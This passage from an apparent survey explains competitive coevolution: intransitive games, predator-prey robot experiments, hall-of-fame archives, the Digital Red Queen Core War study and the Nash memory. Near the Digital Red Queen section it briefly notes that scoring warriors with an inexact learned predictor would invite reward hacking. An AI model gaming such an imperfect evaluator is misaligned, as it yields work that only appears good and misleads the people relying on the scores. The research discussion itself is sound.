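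In Cartlidge's other example, which is harder to escape, one population generates coin tosses and the other predicts them. The desired result is generators that produce heads and tails at random and predictors that guess each equally often. Suppose instead that half of the predictors always guess heads and the other half always guess tails. If heads come up half the time, a predictor that guesses heads with probability *p* is right with probability *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2 = 1/2, whatever *p* is. A predictor that always guesses heads therefore has nothing to gain by changing, even though it would lose every time to a generator that always produced tails.

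People can fall into similar arrangements. On the Western Front in the First World War, opposing troops who faced each other for long periods avoided unnecessary killing. They fired artillery at the same time each day and did not attack during meals. The truces ended when officers rotated the troops and ordered raids on enemy trenches.

In *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning* (1998), Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack used a sequence-prediction game to study how to avoid such states. A generator produces a sequence of zeros and ones, and predictors try to guess each bit before it appears. Friendly and hostile predictors both gain by guessing correctly, but the generator gains when a friendly predictor is right or a hostile one is wrong.

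If the only predictor is friendly, the two sides can reach a perfect score almost at once. The generator produces nothing but zeros, the predictor guesses nothing but zeros, and neither gains from doing anything more difficult. A generator that faces only a hostile predictor gains by being as irregular as possible. Once its sequences are too complicated for any current predictor, all predictors are right about half the time and the two sides disengage.

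Combining all three roles sustained an arms race. The invented figures below show why. In them, the generator's score is the friendly predictor's success rate minus the hostile predictor's.

| Sequence | Friendly predictor | Hostile predictor | Generator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random bits | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Pattern that the friendly predictor learns first | 90% | 60% | 30 |

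Trivial and random sequences no longer score well. The generator needs a pattern that one predictor can learn and the other, hostile predictor has not yet learned. When the hostile predictor learns that pattern, the generator's score falls, and it has to find a new one.

Cartlidge considers the method complicated because it needs a third population. It also assumes that a test can be easy for one opponent and hard for another. For sorting networks, there would have to be lists that the friendly networks can sort and the hostile ones cannot. The idea has nevertheless reappeared in machine learning. In 2020 Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, in which a program designs training environments and is rewarded for the gap between two learners' scores.

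### How much of the trouble comes from intransitivity

Watson and Pollack found that coevolution can fail without intransitivity, which many researchers have treated as the main cause of failure. In their first game the higher number always wins, so strategies cannot beat one another in a loop, yet the populations kept disengaging when each player met only one opponent.

Their second game is less clear evidence that overspecialisation can occur without intransitive loops. With two numbers per player, the player who wins on the number with the larger difference always has the higher total, so the game is transitive. With three or more numbers, wins can form a loop. For example, (4, 3, 0) beats (1, 5, 2), which beats (3, 2, 4), which beats (4, 3, 0). The runs used ten numbers, so loops may have contributed to the overspecialisation. Compare-on-One and Bucci and Pollack's experiments are better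 evidence. *Intransitivity in Coevolution* (2004) also notes that populations can cycle even in transitive problems.

Intransitivity also does not always stop progress. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed about the simplest algorithm possible. Its only player is a pair of numbers of any size. At each step, the algorithm randomly changes the player by at most 1 unit in any direction and keeps the new player if it beats the old one. They proved that in the intransitive game the player improves at a steady average speed.

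This happens even though half of the winning changes are harmful, raising one number but lowering the other by more. The other half raise both numbers. Funes and Pujals's formula, which averages over all winning changes, gives a rise of about 0.12 in each number per accepted change. The rise would be about 0.30 if the player with the higher total always won, so intransitivity here cuts the speed of the search by more than half but doesn't stop it. After 10,000 accepted changes, each number has risen by about 1,240, give or take 50, and the current player has practically no chance of losing to the first one.

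Other rules for deciding contests give worse results. If the winning changes cancel out exactly, the player wanders at random and keeps returning close to where it has been. Funes and Pujals show that this requires a perfect balance, which is very unlikely in practice. In what they call a deceiving game, the average winning change points in a direction that loses. A move straight ahead might lose, while moves ahead and to the left or right win. The player alternates between left and right, winning each time, and ends up far along the losing direction, where almost every earlier player beats it.

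Choosing the best of many mutants at each step solves the second problem but not the first. Accepting only mutants that beat a player's last several predecessors does not help either when the game is perfectly balanced.

The intransitive game is also harder when the numbers have a maximum. Suppose the maximum is 10 and the player has reached (9.9, 9.9). A change that raises both numbers must be very small, while a change that raises one slightly can lower the other by almost 1 and still win. Winning changes that lower the total cover about 19 times as much area as those that raise both numbers. Funes and Pujals prove that the algorithm never settles at the best point in such cases, and suggest making mutations smaller as the player approaches the limit.

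This helps to reconcile their proof with Watson and Pollack's runs, in which quality fell. Each player in those runs had ten numbers, each with a maximum of 10. A win also gives less information about a player with ten numbers, because the contest compares only one of them.

### Population size and mutation rate

Funes and Pujals found that larger populations usually make little difference to how their algorithm behaves. In their set-up, each mutant plays its own parent, so the algorithm compares the two directly. When candidates face a separate population of tests instead, they never play each other, so the algorithm depends on tests that can distinguish between them.

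Population size matters much more in that case. Lehre and Lin's *Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-Evolutionary Algorithms* studies a game called Diagonal, which is close to Watson and Pollack's first game. Each side is a string of bits, and the first player wins if it has at least as many ones as the second. With a large population and a low mutation rate, the algorithm they analyse very probably finds the best strategy in a number of contests that grows only as a power of the string length. Two algorithms that keep one player on each side fail to do this. Loops can't explain the failure, because none are possible in this game. Instead, if the first player is well ahead, it wins both before and after a small mutation, so the result does not show whether the mutation helped.

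Lehre (2024), in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive Co-evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation*, analyses a game that drives its two players in a circle. Each player is a string of bits, and only the number of ones matters. The first player scores better with more ones when the second has many, and with fewer when the second has few. The second scores better with few ones when the first has many, and with many when the first has few. If both start with many ones, the second player loses some, the first follows, the second then adds some, and the first follows again. The solution lies in the middle of this circle, where neither player gains by changing. Lehre proves that a population-based algorithm can find it efficiently under some settings, but that above a certain mutation rate the same algorithm needs exponential time on any problem.

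A coevolutionary algorithm can find a solution and then lose it. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) studies strict Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where either side would do worse by changing alone. It works out how much mutation there can be before an algorithm loses such a pair.

The calculation compares the gain from selection with the loss from mutation. Suppose half of each population plays the equilibrium strategy, so a quarter of all possible pairs are at the equilibrium. If selection picks an equilibrium player with probability 0.7 on each side, the share rises to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Mutation must then leave at least 0.25/0.49, or 51%, of these pairs unchanged, or the share will fall below a quarter. If mutation changes an average of *m* bits in each string, the chance that both strings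 in a pair stay the same is about *e*^(−2*m*). This stays above 51% only if *m* is below about 0.34, or roughly one changed bit for every three strings.

The full theorem also covers populations in which the equilibrium strategy's share differs between the two sides. When mutation is low enough, the algorithm almost certainly keeps the equilibrium for a time that grows exponentially with population size. When mutation is too high, the equilibrium can soon vanish almost completely. But a very low rate slows the search for new strategies, so the best rate for finding an equilibrium may not be the best for keeping it.

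Another approach is to keep part of the evaluation fixed for a while. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes many of coevolution's failures to the lack of a stable reference that also improves. Its method evaluates players against both the changing population of opponents and a fixed opponent, called a marker. It replaces the marker only when the players meet certain criteria. One of the replacement thresholds depends on the game, so the method still needs some knowledge of the problem.

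## Predator and prey robots: measuring progress and keeping past opponents

Experimenters can't directly calculate the true quality of predator and prey robots, as they can for players in number games. Researchers who evolved such robots in the 1990s measured progress by saving the best robots from earlier generations and testing later ones against them. Others used saved robots as opponents during evolution, with mixed results.

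### Pursuit and evasion

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved simulated pursuers and evaders in the mid-1990s. Evolution could change both the neural network that controlled each animal and the placement of its eyes. Pursuers usually ended up with eyes at the front, like cheetahs, and evaders with eyes facing sideways or backwards, like gazelles. Both sides became good at pursuing or evading, but mostly against their current opponents' strategies.

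Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, fixed the robots' bodies and evolved only their controllers. They simulated the Khepera, a small wheeled robot, and repeated their first experiment on real ones with similar results. The two robots started at random angles in a square arena 47 cm wide. The predator had a camera with a 36° field of view. The prey had no camera but could drive twice as fast, at up to 16 cm per second. Both had eight infrared sensors, with a range of 3 to 4 cm and blind spots at the rear left and rear right.

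The controller was a small neural network that connected every sensor to two output units, one for each wheel, and updated the wheel speeds ten times a second. Evolution could change only the connection strengths and the output units' thresholds, a total of 32 numbers for a predator and 22 for a prey.

Each population had 100 members. A robot played ten matches, one against the best opponent from each of the previous ten generations. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 50 seconds, and otherwise the prey scored 1. The best 20 robots in each population then produced five mutated copies apiece. Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment for 100 generations and repeated it ten times.

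In every run, both sides switched between two kinds of strategy. Predators either chased the prey or stayed in one area and attacked when the prey came close. Prey either kept still near a wall or drove around fast.

| | Prey keeps still | Prey drives around |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Predator usually wins | Prey usually wins |
| Predator waits | Prey usually wins | Predator usually wins |

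If predators chase, prey do better by driving around. Predators then do better by waiting, which makes it safer for prey to keep still. Once prey keep still, predators do better by chasing again. In the best run, the prey began driving around at generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and took it up again at generations 58 and 98. Real matches didn't follow the table exactly, because each strategy had many variants and none won every time. In one variant, the prey circled slowly until it sensed the predator and then fled. This could in principle have beaten both kinds of predator, but the prey often failed to notice one coming from a blind spot.

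### Playing across generations

In 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed a way to measure progress when scores depend on the current opponents. After a run, the experimenter plays the best individual of each generation against the best opponent of every earlier generation. Cliff and Miller called the result a CIAO plot, for "current individual against ancestral opponents". Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament also includes opponents from later generations, so a run of 100 generations takes 10,000 pairings (100 × 100).

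The invented tables below show master tournaments for two short runs. A 1 means the predator caught the prey, and bold entries are matches between robots of the same generation. In the first run, both sides keep improving.

| Arms race | Prey 1 | Prey 2 | Prey 3 | Prey 4 | Prey 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predator 2 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predator 3 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
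| Predator 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| Predator 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

In the second, they go through the cycle that Nolfi and Floreano found, but each strategy always wins the matchups it usually won in the original experiments.

| Cycle | Prey 1 (still) | Prey 2 (drives) | Prey 3 (drives) | Prey 4 (still) | Prey 5 (still) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator 1 (chases) | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
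| Predator 2 (chases) | 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Predator 3 (waits) | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Predator 4 (waits) | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| Predator 5 (chases) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The bold entries are the same in both tables, so matches between contemporaries alone cannot distinguish the two runs. The other entries differ. In the arms race, each predator catches all earlier prey and loses to all later prey. In the cycle, predator 3 loses to prey 1, which both earlier predators caught, and predator 5 has the same record as predator 1.

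Results from real tournaments are much less regular. In the best of Nolfi and Floreano's ten runs, predators did about as well against later prey as against earlier prey. Scores in individual runs rose for a while and then suddenly dropped, and the average over all ten runs did not rise.

A full tournament also takes a lot of computing. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon reduced this to a hundredth by using only every tenth generation. Their creatures had bodies made of blocks and competed to get closer to a cube. In one run of 500 generations, champions from around generations 310 and 460 were the only ones in their population that could beat certain opponents from around generations 410 to 430. So the population lost a useful ability before those opponents appeared and recovered it only after they had gone.

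Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen proposed a test that needs less computation, the dominance tournament, which records a new champion only when it beats every champion recorded before it. Miconi and Channon point out that this test discards much of the information in the full table, such as when a population lost an ability.

### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, argues that much of the confusion about coevolution comes from using the word "progress" for three different things. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress against previous opponents, and global progress against all possible opponents. Miconi drew the same distinction earlier in a doctoral thesis, *The Road to Everywhere* (2007).

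The cycle in the second table makes local progress but no historical progress. Each new strategy beats the current opponent, but predator 5 is no better than predator 1.

Historical progress does not imply global progress either, because all the opponents come from a single run. Suppose that every prey in a run flees to the left. Predators could get steadily better at cutting them off on that side, and the master tournament would look like the first table. A prey from another run that fled to the right might still escape them all. Miconi compares inferring global progress from historical progress to testing a machine learning model on its training data, a common mistake, and says that both CIAO plots and master tournaments make this mistake easy to make.

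No one can test a robot against every possible opponent, so global progress has to be estimated. Miconi and Channon recommend matches between individuals from separate runs, because these individuals have had no chance to adapt to each other. Testing a robot against later opponents from its own run gives weaker evidence, because those opponents descend from ones it has met and may behave like them.

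### The hall of fame

If a population forgets how to beat old opponents, an obvious remedy is to keep testing it against them. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew developed this idea in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997). Their "hall of fame" method tests new candidates against a sample of the best individuals from past generations as well as current opponents.

The same paper proposed two other methods. One, competitive fitness sharing, works like the resource sharing that Juillé and Pollack used for density classification. If *N*ⱼ candidates beat opponent *j*, each of them receives 1/*N*ⱼ, and a candidate's score is the sum over all the opponents it beats. Suppose four candidates each beat the same three opponents, while a fifth beats only one, which none of the others can beat. The four score 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 each, and the fifth scores 1. A simple count of wins would have ranked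 the fifth last, and the population would probably have lost the ability to beat that opponent.

Shared sampling chooses a small, varied set of opponents when there is no time to play them all. It picks them one at a time, using results from the previous generation. An opponent scores 1/(1 + *b*) for each candidate it beat, where *b* is the number of opponents already in the sample that also beat that candidate. Suppose the first pick beat candidates 1 to 4. An opponent that beat candidates 1, 2 and 3 now scores 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, while one that beat only candidates 5 and 6 scores 2. The method picks the opponent with two wins because it beat candidates that the first pick did not.

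Rosin and Belew tried the three methods on Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles, and on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. The hall of fame worked better in some cases than playing only recent opponents, but these games are very different from a robot chase.

Nolfi and Floreano tested the hall of fame on their robots by changing only how opponents were chosen. Each robot still played ten matches, but against champions drawn at random from all previous generations. Predators and prey switched strategies much less often, and scores in the master tournament rose steadily to nearly the maximum. Robots from these runs also tended to do better than robots from the earlier runs when the two groups competed, though by less than one would expect from the tournament scores.

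In the next experiment, the prey had a camera with a 240° view. The prey could then improve by refining a strategy instead of abandoning it, and both sides made progress even when they played only recent opponents. The hall of fame raised tournament scores further, especially for the prey. But when robots evolved with the hall of fame played robots evolved without it, those evolved without it tended to win.

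| Prey | Higher master tournament scores | Better in matches between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Without camera | Hall of fame | Hall of fame |
| With camera | Hall of fame | Recent opponents |

The lower row shows greater historical progress with less global progress. This result is a tendency, and the ten runs differed widely. An exception was that predators evolved with the hall of fame beat prey from the other group more often than they beat prey from their own. Later papers often cite the experiment as a failure of the hall of fame without mentioning that the hall of fame had helped when the prey had no camera.

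Nolfi and Floreano's explanation is that a growing archive weakens the arms race. By generation 100, a robot that plays ten opponents drawn from all earlier generations will on average meet only one from the last ten generations. A new trick by current opponents therefore hardly affects the robot's score, so there is little pressure to counter the trick. Nolfi and Floreano expected this disadvantage to grow in longer runs.

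Nolfi and Floreano also questioned whether an all-round best robot exists. They took the best robots from these experiments, stopped them from evolving, and evolved new opponents from scratch against each one. The new opponents soon won nearly every time, even against robots that had done well in the master tournament. Each champion seemed to have some simple weakness that a specialist could find. If no strategy works against everything, they argue, then switching to whatever beats the current opponent is the best a population can do, and cycling should not count as failure.

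Coevolution had a clear advantage in one harder set-up, with 13 obstacles in the arena and light sensors in place of cameras. In eight of ten runs, predators evolved from scratch against a single coevolved prey caught it less than 15% of the time. The first predators almost never caught the prey, so they all scored zero and selection had no better predators to favor. Predators that evolved alongside their prey started with prey that were easy to catch. In nine of ten runs, the best of these predators caught the best prey at least 25% of the time.

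### Holding some opponents back

The 1998 runs lasted only 100 generations. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) ran a similar chase for 150,000 generations, with different simulated robots and a method intended to produce global progress. The method adapts a standard precaution from machine learning, training on some of the data and checking the result on the rest.

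Each population has 80 members, and the two sides take turns evolving. The method first sorts the 80 opponents into ten groups with similar results and picks the best of each, so that the chosen opponents are varied. Ten candidates then evolve against those ten opponents for 100 generations. The method then ranks the new candidates together with the 80 existing members of their own population and keeps the best 80. The ranking uses results against all 80 opponents and gives more weight to results against strong ones.

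The last step removes candidates that have improved only against the opponents they trained on. Suppose that before training, a candidate could beat 5 of the 10 chosen opponents and 40 of the other 70. After training, it beats 8 of the 10 but only 30 of the 70. Its total has fallen from 45 to 38, so it ranks below its ancestor if we ignore the weights.

Simione and Nolfi compared this with two other versions and ran each five times. The simplified version picks the ten strongest opponents, whether or not they are alike, and gives all results equal weight. The plain version evolves all 80 candidates against all 80 opponents, which leaves no opponents for checking.

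| Version | Historical progress until generation (predators, prey) | Global progress until generation (predators, prey) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 130,000, 140,000 | 80,000, 120,000 |
| Simplified | 140,000, 140,000 | 90,000, 110,000 |
| Plain | None | None |

The test for historical progress was whether robots did significantly better against old opponents than against current ones. The test for global progress was whether later robots did better than earlier ones against opponents from generation 150,000. With the full method, the final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, where a higher score means a faster capture.

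The plain version played far more matches per generation than the others, so a shortage of testing can't explain why it made no progress. The full version's predators stopped improving slightly earlier than the simplified version's, but at a higher level. In matches between separate runs, robots from the full version did better than those from either of the others. These matches are the strongest evidence of global progress because the opponents had evolved separately, whereas the opponents from generation 150,000 descended from ones that the earlier robots had fought.

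The comparison did not include a hall of fame. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, supplied one, with four methods that each had the same computing budget of 75 billion simulation steps per run:

- Archive is an ordinary hall of fame and draws opponents from it at random.
- Maxsolve* keeps at most 25,000 opponents and discards those that another stored robot matches or beats in every period of the run. Nolfi and Pagliuca adapted it from an archive by Edwin de Jong.
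- Archive* has ten populations on each side that all add to one shared hall of fame, which makes the stored opponents more varied.
- Generalist keeps no archive. It trains ten candidates against ten of the 80 current opponents and then checks them against all 80, much as Simione and Nolfi's method does.

The experiment ran each of the four methods ten times and took a champion predator and a champion prey from each run. All 40 predators then played all 40 prey. A predator scored the fraction of the time limit left when it caught the prey, and the prey scored the fraction it had survived.

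| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

All four methods made global progress over the whole run, but the ordinary hall of fame did worst. Only Generalist improved from every tenth of the run to the next. Since Archive* did better than Archive on the same budget, the variety of the stored opponents apparently matters as well as their age. None of the four methods was plain coevolution, so the experiment does not show whether a hall of fame is better or worse than no archive.

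Even good all-round champions had odd weaknesses. One Generalist predator did well against most prey, but when a certain prey moved back and forth, the predator spun on the spot. This fits Nolfi and Floreano's suspicion that every champion has a specialist that can beat it. But the two later studies do not support their stronger suggestion that cycling may be the best a population can do, since populations in both improved for a long time against opponents they had not met.

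### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) replaced random mutation with a language model and robots with programs that fight in Core War. In this 1984 game, players write short programs, called warriors, that share the memory of a simulated computer. The memory typically has 8,000 cells arranged in a ring, and the warriors take turns executing one instruction at a time. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including another warrior's code. A warrior's process dies when it tries to execute a cell that holds data instead of an instruction, so one common strategy is to scatter data through the memory. Others are to make many copies of the warrior or to search for the enemy before striking.

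The search starts with one warrior and adds a new champion each round, keeping the older ones unchanged as a hall of fame. In the full version, it evolves each new warrior to do well in a battle with all the previous champions together. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a short manual of the game's programming language and an existing warrior, and rewrites the warrior to try to improve it.

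In a battle among *N* warriors, *N* points are awarded at a constant rate during the battle, and the warriors still alive at each moment split them equally. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A warrior therefore gains both by surviving and by killing others early.

Within a round, the search keeps a grid of warriors sorted by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. A new warrior competes only with the one already in its cell, so a weak but unusual design can survive long enough to lead to something better. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search found much weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

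The first experiments ran a single round against each of 294 fixed opponents, all warriors written by people. Of these human warriors, 96% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 28% of them, so individual warriors were clearly overspecialised. Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% on average.

The next experiment ran many rounds from each of 96 human-written starting warriors and measured generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that a new warrior beat or tied. The search never used these results to choose warriors, so they test global progress against opponents from outside the run. Average generality rose over the rounds. One of the strongest warriors beat 80% of the human-written ones and tied another 4%.

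Generality also rose when each new warrior had to beat only the previous round's champion. However, Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer cycles (rock-paper-scissors loops of three champions) when new warriors faced up to ten past champions instead of one. So these warriors improved on average even when cycles were common, much as players did in Funes and Pujals's intransitive number game.

Warriors from separate runs became more alike in which opponents they could beat, while their code stayed just as varied. This suggests that different programs were arriving at the same general way of fighting. The trend was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. At the observed rate, complete agreement would take an exponential number of rounds.

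The method shares a weakness with Nolfi and Floreano's hall of fame. As the list of champions grows, each new one makes up a smaller part of the opposition, so the task changes less with each round. The champions also form a single line and never adapt to their successors. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at once. Later archives limit the growing list by keeping only selected opponents. Some language-model training now uses a similar store of past tasks or opponents.

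Measuring a warrior's generality requires 317 simulated battles, so Kumar and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to predict it from the source code. The model explained 46% of the variation in generality among warriors it had not seen. The researchers suggest using these predictions to screen out weak warriors or even to replace the simulations. Replacing the simulations would make reward hacking possible, because the predictions are not exact.

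## The Nash memory: deciding what counts as a solution

Nolfi and Floreano suspected that no robot is best against every opponent. If so, someone has to define "best" before a search can aim for the best robot. A solution concept is a rule for what counts as best, and the same results can produce different winners under different rules.

### Four rules and four winners

Let *g*(*s*, *t*) be the score of candidate *s* on test *t*. In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 10.

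| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Candidate B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Candidate C | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Candidate D | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

Service (2008), in *Co-optimization*, gives formal definitions of the main solution concepts. Four of them choose as follows.

| Solution concept | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum expected utility | Largest average of *g*(*s*, *t*) over all tests *t* | A |
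| Best worst case | Largest value of min *g*(*s*, *t*) over all tests *t* | B |
| Pareto-optimal set | Every *s* that no other candidate dominates | A, B and C |
| Nash equilibrium | Probabilities that neither side gains by changing alone | A half the time, C half the time |

D drops out of the Pareto-optimal set because B does better on Test 1 and equally well on Test 2.

The Nash equilibrium treats the table as a game between one player who picks candidates and another who picks tests. Each may choose at random with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If the players use probabilities *p*(*s*) and *q*(*t*), the expected score is

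*G*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) *q*(*t*) *g*(*s*, *t*), summed over all candidates and tests.

The first player wants a high score and the second wants a low one. The pair (*p*, *q*) is an equilibrium if *G*(*p*′, *q*) ≤ *G*(*p*, *q*) ≤ *G*(*p*, *q*′) for all alternatives *p*′ and *q*′. If the first player plays A and C equally often, the average score is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 on Test 1 and (2 + 8)/2 = 5 on Test 2, so the second player can't push the average below 5. If the second player uses Test 1 with probability 3/7, A and C both average 5 and B averages 4, so the first player can't raise the average above 5.

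The right rule depends on how people will use the result. If the two tests are kinds of job that arrive equally often, A is the best choice. If an opponent can see which candidate is in use before picking the test, B is safest. If the opponent may know the probabilities but not which candidate comes next, the mixture is the right choice.

### When the algorithm has a different goal from its designer

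Sevan Ficici, who had worked on the sequence-prediction game with friendly and hostile predictors, wrote his 2004 doctoral thesis on solution concepts. He argued that many of coevolution's familiar failures arise because the algorithm implements a different solution concept from the one its designer intended.

The table shows how this can happen. Suppose the designer wants A, the candidate with the best average over all tests, but the algorithm averages over the current test population. If a share *q* of that population is Test 1, A averages 2 + 7*q* and C averages 8 − 7*q*, so A leads only while *q* is above 3/7. Tests are rewarded for defeating candidates, so Test 2 spreads while A is common. Once *q* falls below 3/7, C takes over, Test 1 spreads in turn, and A comes back. At every step the algorithm correctly picks the candidate with the best average over the current test population, but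 the designer wanted the best average over all tests.

A designer who wants B is worse off, because average scoring will never select it, however long the run or large the archive. B averages 4 whatever the value of *q*, while the better of A and C always averages at least 5. The designer can get B only by changing the scoring rule.

### Monotonic progress

Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, separates this problem from forgetting. He imagines an algorithm that keeps everything it discovers and reports its best solution from time to time. He shows that whether the reported solutions steadily improve depends on the solution concept. The Nash equilibrium guarantees steady improvement, but the concept that conventional coevolution implements does not.

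Ficici defines a preference relation for comparing solutions without knowing their true quality. As Service states it, solution α is preferred to solution β if every collection of candidates and tests in which β is a solution can be expanded into one in which α is a solution. This means α can always overtake β as more candidates and tests become known. Progress is not monotonic if new candidates or tests can displace a solution and later ones can bring it back.

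Averages allow this. Suppose the algorithm has found A and C but only Test 2. It reports C, which scores 8. When it finds Test 1, A's average is 5.5 and C's is 4.5, so it reports A. Then it finds Test 3, on which A scores 3 and C scores 6. The averages are now 4.67 and 5, so it reports C again, even though it has kept every test. The average will be right once the algorithm has found every test, but in most problems that never happens. Conventional coevolution also discards old tests, which makes the problem worse.

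Later tests can outweigh a bad result in an average, but they can't make a beaten mixture a Nash equilibrium again. The simplest example is a symmetric zero-sum game, where both players have the same options and one gains whatever the other loses. A mixture is an equilibrium among the known strategies only if none of them beats it on average. If the search finds a strategy that does, the old mixture can never again be an equilibrium, because that strategy is now among the known ones.

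This argument holds only if the verdicts are exact and the memory is complete. If a judge mistakenly records a win, the loser's defeat is as permanent as if it had really lost.

### How the Nash memory works

In 2003 Ficici and Jordan Pollack turned the idea into an archive called the Nash memory, for symmetric zero-sum games. Wang (2017), in *Turing Learning with Nash Memory*, describes its two sets of strategies. The set *N* contains the strategies in the current mixture. The set *M* is a buffer for strategies that the mixture does not use at present but may need later. Each update has five steps:

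1. The search supplies some new strategies.
2. Each new strategy plays against the mixture, and only those with an average payoff above zero go on to the next step.
3. The memory combines these winners with *N* and *M* and finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies. It uses linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints.
4. Strategies with a probability above zero in the new equilibrium become *N*, and the others go into *M*.
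5. If *M* is over its size limit, the memory discards some of its strategies. It might remove those with the lowest average payoff, those that past mixtures used least, or a random selection.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the payoff is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If the memory contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so paper is in *N* and rock is in *M*. The search then produces scissors, which passes the entry test because it beats paper.

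Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors in the new mixture. To avoid losing to rock on average, the mixture needs *p* ≥ *s*. To avoid losing to paper, it needs *s* ≥ *r*, and to avoid losing to scissors, it needs *r* ≥ *p*. All three hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each is 1/3. Nothing can beat this mixture, so the memory stops changing.

This result depends on the buffer, *M*, having kept rock. If *M* had had no room, the memory would have contained only paper and scissors and would have switched to pure scissors. Rock would then have beaten scissors, paper would have beaten rock, and the memory itself would have cycled. Room for one strategy is enough to prevent that in this game, but nobody knows in advance how much room a larger game needs.

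Other methods handle the same game less well. The dominance tournament accepts only a champion that beats all its predecessors, so it stops at paper because scissors loses to rock. A hall of fame could keep all three strategies but would not specify how often to play each. The Pareto-optimal set has the same limitation. It contains all three because, as *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* puts it, none "stands out as being better than the others".

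### Experiments and extensions

Ficici and Pollack tested the memory on Watson and Pollack's intransitive number game. Beating a good mixture may take several mutations at once, so they let the search evolve against an unchanging mixture for 30 generations before updating the memory. The ten best strategies served as parents for 90 offspring. Between memory updates, the search is ordinary evolution with a fixed fitness function.

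According to Wang, the Nash memory did better than the dominance tournament and an archive of the best individuals from recent generations. This is good evidence that the Nash memory copes with intransitivity, but the game is unusually favourable to it. Strategies in the game beat one another in loops throughout, which a mixture can handle but a list of champions can't.

In most coevolution problems, candidates and tests are different kinds of thing, so the problem is not symmetric. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended the guarantee to such problems by giving each side its own memory. With the four candidates above, suppose the memories start with A and Test 2. C scores 8 on Test 2, so it replaces A, which moves to the buffer. C scores only 1 on Test 1, so Test 1 enters the test memory. The new equilibrium brings A back and plays A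 and C equally often. If the search then proposes B, the memory rejects it, because B averages only 4 against the stored tests and the current mix of A and C averages 5.

Wang found a possible fault in the extended entry test, which adds together the results of two new strategies, one for each side. If a new candidate gains 1 but the new test paired with it loses 2, the total is −1 and the memory rejects both, even though the candidate is useful. Wang therefore judges the two separately. The fault did not affect the original experiments, because their search always supplied the best reply for each side.

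Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues later applied the parallel version to generative adversarial networks. Its solutions suffered less from mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image, and were harder to exploit than those of ordinary adversarial networks. They proved that the method converges to a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, where neither side can find a better reply with its available computing resources, though a more powerful search might still find one.

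### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers what the memory does with new strategies but not whether the search will find any. If the search never finds scissors, the memory's solution will remain paper. Finding a useful strategy can be very hard even when the opponent never changes. In *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt*, Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues (2023) study a security game in which an attacker and a defender contest a set of resources. Their experiments used ten resources and 40 time steps, so a strategy was a string of 400 bits. They proved that deciding whether any strategy can reach a given payoff against one fixed opponent is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

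Lehre and colleagues could not calculate the best possible play, so they compared algorithms using something like a shared archive. They collected champions from both algorithms at regular intervals and scored each algorithm's current players by their worst result against all the champions so far. This applies the best-worst-case rule to only the available opponents.

The Nash memory likewise guarantees progress only against known opponents. Suppose we modify rock-paper-scissors so that a player loses 5 points when beaten by scissors and 1 point when beaten by anything else. Moving from rock to paper is correct when the search has found only those two strategies, but it raises the largest possible loss from 1 to 5. In Miconi's terms, the guarantee covers historical progress, and global progress follows only if the search eventually finds the strategies that matter.

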